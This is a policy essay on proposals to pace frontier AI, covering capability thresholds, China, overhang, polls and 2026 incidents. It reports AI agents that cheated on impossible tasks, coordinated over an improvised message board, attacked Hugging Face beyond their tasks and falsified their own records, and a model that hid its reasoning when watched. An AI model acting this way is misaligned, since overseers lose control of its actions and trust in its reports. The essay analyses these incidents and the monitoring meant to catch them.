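Under their other, more immediately practical principle, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI favours using perplexity to measure capability, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had made the case for perplexity on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

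Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the test text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product of these is 1/16. Because there are two tokens, we take the square root, which is 1/4, and then divide 1 by it to get a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

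Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 becomes about 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 about 0.69. On a test drawn from OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it began to use a model that scored about 0.76. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, OpenAI's models have gone from a perplexity of about 2.7 to 2.1, and he expects the next transformative capabilities at a perplexity of about 2.

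Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary benchmarks because models soon get nearly everything right on those, while perplexity has stayed useful since GPT-2. It would also show progress regardless of how much of the research AI had done. He fears that AI could transform research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, as suddenly as it has transformed mathematics. He thinks this could happen as soon as 2027, and that safety research would probably not keep up.

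He admits that nobody could have known which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear at the next one. A perplexity limit would therefore show how far developers had gone, but not how dangerous the next step would be. That uncertainty may be a good reason to stop and look, but it makes any particular number hard to defend.

### Monitorability as the first test

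Altman and Brockman want the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought to do this. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explains that this method may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out. Testers have already found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, which wrote down much less when they told it that someone was reading.

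Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His example of a milestone is finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring the chain of thought. Developers would barely slow down if researchers found one quickly, but progress past the limit would stop indefinitely if they never did and everyone kept the promise. OpenAI's proposal could therefore become a pause of no fixed length, even if nobody called it a pause.

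### Pachocki's doubts about the measure

Pachocki acknowledges four problems. One is that developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's head of AI makes the same objection in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki hopes that developers can find a fair comparison if they are open with one another. OpenAI's current test doesn't allow one because other companies cannot run their models on OpenAI's private code.

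Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and Google DeepMind researchers warn, according to PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. More seriously, perplexity misses advances made after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but leaves its score unchanged. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more dangerous, which is presumably why OpenAI would use other evaluations too.

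Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. As models approach the minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, thresholds set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger gains between safety checks, just when developers most needed to take small steps.

### Whether pacing is enough

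Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the plan falls well short of what the danger requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the "top" in Anthropic's race to the top "woefully inadequate". He says Amodei has to believe that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, but asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so draws other companies into that race as well as the race to be responsible.

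Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company has more power to improve its rivals' behaviour but also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two. He still thinks its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz backs several of the legislative proposals, including those to protect state laws and keep companies liable for harm.

Häggström calculates how little time Anthropic's voluntary rule would add. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway progress from a loss of control, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If an older model continued at half speed, as in the example above, the waits would add only 42 days.

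In September, Amodei said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Lifland estimates that the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would add five months at most, so most of that year or two would have to come from extensions to the wait or from the capability thresholds. The wait could also let evaluators stop a flawed model from shaping its successor, but only if they found the problem within the 60 to 90 days.

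### The companies' interest in a slowdown

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacks Amodei's plan from the other side in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that only the big laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules would require, so they would write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

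The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would place little burden on a start-up that makes videos, though it might discourage one that hoped to catch up with Anthropic. Amodei also addresses the officials' power. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says they should follow a well-defined administrative process when blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. This safeguard against abuse is brief for such a large power.

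Amodei's own description of the benefits is better evidence of self-interest. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is how to persuade a company that fears falling behind, but it also describes an arrangement in which today's leaders keep their lead. OpenAI likewise says it wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Both companies would benefit from a rule that made their rivals accept burdens the two had already chosen to accept.

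Anthropic's sharpest critics have accused it of being insincere about slowing down. When the company raised the option of a slowdown in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of a share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic wanted the government to save people from Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since delayed a model and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Marcus's description "cost-free" no longer fits, although outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account of how large the costs are.

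Some parts of the plan are more credible than others because they would hurt the companies that support them. Anthropic would gain from a federal law that overrode stricter state laws or protected it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both provisions. His claim that a waiting period should last 60 to 90 days deserves more suspicion, because the wait would do Anthropic little harm if every competitor had to observe it too.

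### Missing numbers and missing enforcers

Constantin points out that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit would be or who would check that developers respect it. The post also doesn't specify what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is the closest thing to a number, but he offers it as a forecast of new capabilities, not as a proposed limit. Altman seems to accept the criticism. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

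Amodei's outline is more definite. It specifies a number of days and would let the government block a model. He still has to persuade Congress to pass it, and under its thresholds officials would have to judge whether safety had improved enough to match a gain in capability. Lifland thinks such judgements will inevitably be disputed while the science of risk assessment is so immature, though he would still trust the government more than the companies to make them. He would prefer to cap the compute that developers use for AI research. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei objects that limits on computers may be easier to get around than assessments of how a model behaves.

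## The case for pressing on, and the argument from China

People who oppose any slowdown mostly argue that the danger is overstated, that a pause would cause a sudden jump in capability later, that the power to stop AI would be held by too few people, and that a rival, usually China, would take the lead. They also argue that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Some of these arguments conflict. For example, someone who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology has little reason to fear a rival getting a few months ahead.

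### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is probably the best-known sceptic. He argues that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text and so never acquire a working model of the physical world or a reliable ability to plan, so he thinks making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also denies that an intelligent machine would seek power by default, because he thinks people got that drive from evolution and engineers need not build it into machines. He has compared regulating superintelligence now to regulating fast transatlantic flights in 1925, before anyone knew how to build the aircraft.

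The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned well enough to break into a company, even if they lacked an understanding of the physical world. LeCun could be right that language models will never become superintelligent and still be wrong to conclude that they are safe. Meta's current chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is much more worried than LeCun. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay Wang published on 22 November, in which he finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

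People can also doubt the technology without opposing regulation. Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable and far from general intelligence, yet he signed the 2023 call for a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics too, but they still want governments to pay for research on the risks. If nobody can build a superintelligence for decades, a ban on building one would do little harm in the meantime. Sceptics have a better case against waiting periods and limits on training, which would hold back systems that companies can build now.

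### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that lets capability jump when somebody finally puts them to use. Altman used the idea in February 2023, in OpenAI's essay "Planning for AGI and beyond", to argue for building AGI sooner. He thought progress would be more gradual if it came while chips were still scarce. Applied to a pause, the argument has four steps:

1. A model's ability depends on the compute its developer uses in training, the data, and how efficiently the training methods use both.
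2. A pause stops developers from training large models, but chip factories keep working, researchers keep improving their methods on small models, and companies keep collecting data.
3. When the pause ends, developers can use everything that has piled up at once.
4. Capability then rises in one step instead of over several years, and nobody has had the models in between to learn from.

Suppose that better methods make each chip three times as effective every year, which is the estimate MIRI relies on, and that the number of chips available to a developer also triples every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or 729-fold over three years. If developers paused only training for three years, while chips and methods kept improving at this rate, a developer's next model could use 729 times as much effective compute as its last one. AI would then be about as advanced as it would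 have been without the pause, but the world would have skipped the intermediate models that might have given a warning.

If the pause also stopped research on training methods, the jump would be 27-fold. Developers would have made that much progress in 18 months without a pause, so the three-year pause would delay them by only 18 months. If chip production stopped as well, there would be no jump, and the delay would be the full three years. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research partly to limit the jump, but it lets monitored factories keep making chips, so some overhang would remain. On these figures, the six-month halt in training proposed in the 2023 letter would have led to a threefold jump.

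Governments could also end a pause gradually. Raising the limit on training threefold each year would spread the 729-fold increase over six years. That would work only while governments could enforce the limit, and a large stock of idle chips would let anyone who broke it move quickly.

The argument therefore works well against a long halt that covers only training and ends all at once. It is much weaker against pacing, because developers who keep training new models put their chips and methods to use as they go. Altman doesn't seem to have been guided by the argument for long. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production, whereas the argument favors keeping chips scarce.

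### Who would hold the power to stop AI

Officials who can block a model can also favour one company over another, or punish a developer whose chatbot annoys them. Le Pogam raises a version of this objection, complaining that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials. Governments would need much greater powers to enforce a worldwide halt than to enforce a licensing law.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may free them from this need. The paper makes this argument about China, but it would also apply to an elected government that had sole control of the best models.

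Secrecy is a related worry. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* warned in 2025 that American companies and their government were moving towards closed development. The most advanced systems would then stay unpublished, and even allied governments would find it harder to judge how close anyone was to AGI.

But pressing on also concentrates power, because so few companies can afford to stay at the frontier. Chris Miller, in *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق*, a column on the chip war, puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion after its stock market debut, against $22 billion for the Chinese developer Z.ai. If nobody restrains the leading companies, a handful of executives will make decisions that affect everyone.

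The American government can also hold models back without a law written for the purpose, as it did when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models. People who fear arbitrary power should prefer a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal to such improvised controls. They can still reasonably reject a worldwide halt, which would involve far broader powers that courts might be unable to review.

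### Trump's reasons for refusing

President Trump rejects a slowdown. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and vowing not to allow rules that would destroy its potential. He calls AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch, and says he is proud that the United States leads the world in it.

His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, puts more weight on security. On 20 November he said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

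Only some of these reasons depend on China. If Beijing offered to slow down, Trump could still object that the benefits were too great to delay and that no international body should control American companies. An agreement with China would remove the argument his officials make most often, but it might not change his mind.

### What the argument from China assumes

The full argument is that the United States must not slow down because China is racing for the same goal, would not slow down in return, could win with even a small lead, and would use its victory in a way worse than the disaster a slowdown might prevent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a blunt version of this argument in 2023, when he called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all.

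Anthropic's paper makes the most detailed recent case for most of these premises, but it doesn't rule out slowing down. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Four months after the paper was published, Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing.

### What China is racing for

Some Chinese companies want to build the most powerful AI they can. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

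The Chinese government's priorities are less clear. Its AI+ Initiative aims to get AI into factories, services and government offices, and it also favours robotics. Anthropic treats this as part of the same contest, which it divides into four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Cairo Review replies that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. Both accounts could be true, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the army can run them without the company's help.

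A government that mainly wants AI in its factories would give up less by agreeing to limit the most advanced models than one that mainly wants to reach AGI first. But a government can change its priorities, particularly if its rival keeps saying that the first country to reach AGI will rule the world.

### Whether Beijing would slow down too

The US and Chinese governments now talk about AI regularly. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in the United States in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it. UDN's Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says the two governments agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and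 to meet again in the last quarter of the year.

Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping met again, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In early November Bessent said the two sides would use it to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

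UDN reported in advance that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November, but this report is not evidence that the session took place.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a similar pledge about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

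None of these agreements limits how capable anyone's models may become. The two countries are also building separate international groups. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose membership soon grew from 29 countries to 37, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership of 26 signatories that aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but Trump rejects any such scheme.

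There has been no good test of whether China would reciprocate, because the American government has not offered a mutual slowdown. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as Cold War thinking, but that reaction is a poor guide to how it would answer an American president, because Amodei runs a private company that had spent the spring urging Washington to tighten controls on chip sales to China.

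Chinese companies' safety record gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. The DeepSeek model dates from 2025, and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises, but the differences are large. But China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, mainly to control political content, so its government could restrain its developers if it chose to.

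### The size of the American lead

Estimates of the lead vary a great deal because people measure different things:

| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best models | At least several months, with the United States ahead | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Time for a Chinese company to catch up if American developers halted | About six months | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
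| Total compute in the chips each company makes in 2026 | Huawei's equals 4 per cent of Nvidia's | An analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Chip technology | China is "probably many years behind" | Bessent, in The Straits Times, November 2026 |
| Annual recurring revenue in August 2026 | Anthropic's was 65 times that of Moonshot, a Chinese developer | Miller |

The US lead over China is much smaller in models than in chips and money. Anthropic attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. It accuses Chinese companies of distilling models on a large scale without permission.

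If Anthropic is right about distillation, a pause by American developers would help Chinese companies less than people usually fear. A company can stay close behind a rival by copying it, but it can't get ahead that way. If American developers stopped making better models, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy and would have to rely on their own research and their smaller supply of chips. They could catch up in six months and still need much longer to build a lead. But they have strong researchers, so they would probably get ahead eventually if American developers paused for a long time and they didn't.

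### What export controls have done

The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Anthropic calls the controls highly successful and cites Chinese executives who say a shortage of compute is their main constraint. Miller compares two Chinese manufacturers. CXMT, which makes memory chips and faces lighter restrictions, imported a lot of equipment and expanded quickly. SMIC, which makes processors under tighter restrictions, has not kept up with demand. The comparison is imperfect because the companies make different products, but it suggests that controls on equipment limit production.

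Chinese companies get around the chip controls by renting computers in other countries and buying smuggled hardware. Miller thinks these sources may provide half or more of China's AI compute. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a somewhat lower forecast from the Institute for Progress, that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules to restrict these rentals. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

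The Cairo Review argues that export controls on chips have failed, since DeepSeek built advanced models despite them. It also argues that they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and led China to restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals. The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies but not kept them far from the frontier. They could matter more if AI does a growing share of AI research, because a country with more chips could then do more research.

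Washington's own policy doesn't fit the belief that a lead of a few months will decide everything. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-best type of AI chip, on the condition that the government gets a share of the revenue. China has ordered few of the chips, but a president who held that belief would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell China hardware that could help it catch up.

### Whether a small lead decides the outcome

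A lead matters more as progress gets faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a country six months ahead can automate tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival can. If AI speeds up its own development until that length doubles every month, a six-month lead means tasks 64 times as long. The claim that a small lead is decisive therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement.

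Cyberattacks are the best current example of how even a short lead could help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything similar. Such an attack would be serious, but it would not give China control of the world. Anthropic says the word "race" can mislead people into expecting a finish line.

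Some strategists fear that a rival will gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its owner can get its way over everyone else. The United States did not gain such an advantage when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, though a superintelligence might give its owner more power than a small nuclear arsenal did.

The Cairo Review's main objection is that if a small lead is decisive, trying to get one could start a war, because the losing side would not wait for its rival to win. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those companies' chips. The United States might do the same to China. Either country might act on a mistaken belief that the other was about to win.

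### A Chinese victory or a shared disaster

The argument for pressing on requires only that a slowdown would make Chinese dominance much more likely and a disaster only slightly less likely. It doesn't depend on the claim that Chinese dominance would be worse than human extinction, which few people defend.

Suppose that slowing down cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raised the chance that China would control the most powerful AI by 20 points. Pressing on would then be better if Chinese control were more than a quarter as bad as extinction. If slowing down instead cut the chance of extinction by 10 points and raised the chance of Chinese control by 5, pressing on would be better only if Chinese control were more than twice as bad as extinction. These figures are invented, but they show that how bad Chinese control would be matters less to the dispute than how much a slowdown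 would change each risk.

Anthropic has reasons to think Chinese control would be very bad. It cites the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, where the security services use facial recognition and collect biometric data, and says China has sold similar technology to other autocrats. A dictatorship with automated repression might also last far longer than any so far, since it would depend less on people who could refuse orders.

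But China would gain control only if its developers could control what they built. If they lost control of a superintelligence, the Chinese government would be among the victims. So anyone who doubts that American companies can align such a system, and thinks Chinese companies are less careful, should expect a shared disaster quite often if China builds it first. That risk is a reason to fear China getting there first, but campaigners give the same reason for stopping everyone.

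### Lead first, or stop calling it a race

Some people would slow down only with a lead, because a lead gives a country time to be cautious. Anthropic says that talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capability. It also warns that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without proper precautions, and make governments afraid to regulate.

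The size of the lead over China limits how long a slowdown could last. If China did not slow down as well, the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research would use up the entire lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, and would far exceed the lead of several months that it estimated in May.

The Cairo Review argues that this approach creates the danger it is supposed to prevent. It calls the AI arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which each country speeds up because it expects the other to. It also cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". On this view, Washington should bring China into the work on common safety rules now, without waiting to extend its lead.

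China's AI ambitions are older than the American controls. Its plan to become a leading centre of AI by 2030 dates from 2017, and Anthropic notes that China's big investments in chips also came before 2022. So American talk of a race did not create the rivalry, although it may have made it worse. The controls also have not ended all cooperation, as some feared they would, since Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington announced its new curbs.

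Former American officials told Chow that talking now also helps Washington learn what China can do and where it is vulnerable. That knowledge benefits the United States whether it later slows down or speeds up. But the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, and the trade truce runs out in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A quarrel over chips could therefore end the safety talks too.

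## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether societies act on AI only after something goes wrong. In July OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, and other break-ins came to light soon afterwards. Pollsters had been asking Americans about the pace of AI since 2023, so the reaction can be compared with earlier opinion. But in the same months models became much better at hacking, the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections, so the incidents did not necessarily cause the changes that followed them.

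### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. By mistake, it gave some of them impossible tasks. Many of these agents started looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so noticed one another.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results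 would help the group. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

The investigators think the hundreds of agents that attacked another company did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents had soon found a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any answer they had not reached by the intended route. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.

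Amodei says the damage was minimal, so any alarm has to rest on how the agents behaved. A reader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can point to faults that engineers know how to fix, such as broken tasks and poor isolation, and to the agents' modest aim of passing a test. A reader who agrees with Yudkowsky can reply that agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves within hours and knowingly broke the rules. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found some successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. This should worry both readers, because engineers rely on those records to find faults.

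The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders in when making some editorial judgements.

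The public knows a good deal about this attack because the company responsible chose to let people examine it. METR has since asked for more thorough inquiries, in which outside researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. That is an informed opinion about how much the attack should matter, but it doesn't show how many other people changed their minds.

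The attack does seem to have affected what companies disclosed. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Nobody outside Anthropic had known about these cases for months, and it announced them within two weeks of the public learning what OpenAI's agents had done. The timing suggests that this news prompted Anthropic's disclosure, though the company might have published its findings anyway.

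### Mythos Preview and alarm without an accident

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful comparison because its hacking skill alarmed people in the spring of 2026 even though no accident had drawn attention to it.

American officials responded to capabilities of this kind by imposing export controls on two later Anthropic models and restrictions on GPT-5.6. By the end of November, the attack on Hugging Face had not led to any federal measure as binding. So in this one comparison, officials did more about a measured ability to cause harm than about agents that had misbehaved.

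That doesn't mean test results are generally more persuasive than incidents. Officials already had export controls and could use them without asking Congress. They also understood the danger, since governments have worried about hackers for decades. Governments have no comparable experience of software that organises itself to cheat, and no agency whose job is to stop it.

Private organisations reacted to the same capability by fixing their software. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* describes the response on 21 October after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The American cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. Banks, airlines, telecoms companies and governments had to respond, and the disruption reached Wikipedia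 and parts of the BBC.

People responded quickly to the flaws AI found, without waiting for a disaster. But a bank that repairs its website protects itself, whatever other banks do. A developer that slows down is the only one put at a disadvantage, while everyone benefits, including its rivals. The quick response is therefore good evidence that people will act on a danger before it does harm when acting is in their own interest, but weak evidence that they would agree to a slowdown.

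### What the polls can and cannot show

Three of the most widely quoted polls appear to show Americans becoming less worried about AI. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in August 2023, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Those figures come from a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. In May 2026, 71 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a figure of 64 per cent for 24 to 28 September, from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. These figures alone are weak evidence that the attack on Hugging Face reassured people.

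These polls can't measure a change in opinion because their questions were different. The first was about what people wanted to happen, and the others were about what they thought of the present pace. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it down, for fear of China. The samples also differed, because YouGov draws on volunteers while NORC recruits its panel by random sampling.

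Even the list of possible answers matters. YouGov's figure fell from 71 to 65 per cent in about three weeks, between two polls for the same client, The Economist. The answers to the first poll add up to 100 per cent, so it apparently had no "not sure" option. In the second, which YouGov (2026) carried out from 29 May to 1 June, 12 per cent gave none of the three main answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports an even larger undecided group. Leaving out people without an opinion changes the picture:

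| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov (2026), 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

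The last column turns YouGov's six-point fall in May into a three-point rise. It assumes that undecided people would have split in the same way as everyone else, which nobody knows. It also leaves the AP-NORC poll looking odd, with at least four times as many people as in any other poll saying that AI is moving too slowly. That probably reflects the sample or the wording. (The figure of 27 per cent for "about right" comes from Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*; Labow rounds it to a quarter.)

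The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is a pair of YouGov polls that seem to have used the same question, one taken before the attack and the other only days after the news broke. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast went from 65 to 63 per cent. Each figure could be off by about three points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a difference of nearly five points or more. The share fell from 66 to 56 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among independents, but the samples for each group are too small to support conclusions about either change.

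The attack did not produce a sudden jump in this measure, but it may have had a slower effect. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent said yes in September, the highest share so far, up from 36 per cent in August. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could be chance. If the rise was real, public warnings from inside the industry that month may have caused it. Amodei had called for pacing on 12 September, one researcher had publicly quit Anthropic, and another had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. In the same poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

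British evidence also suggests that the public heeded the warnings. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one person in four said the warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. Most of this group had only cut down, and people are poor judges of why they changed a habit. But the incident may have reached the public indirectly, by alarming insiders such as Amodei, whose warnings then alarmed others.

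### Concern that was already rising

Attitudes to AI had been growing more negative well before July. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found 63 per cent of voters extremely or very worried in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that the share of Americans with a negative view of AI had risen from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in the three years to May 2026.

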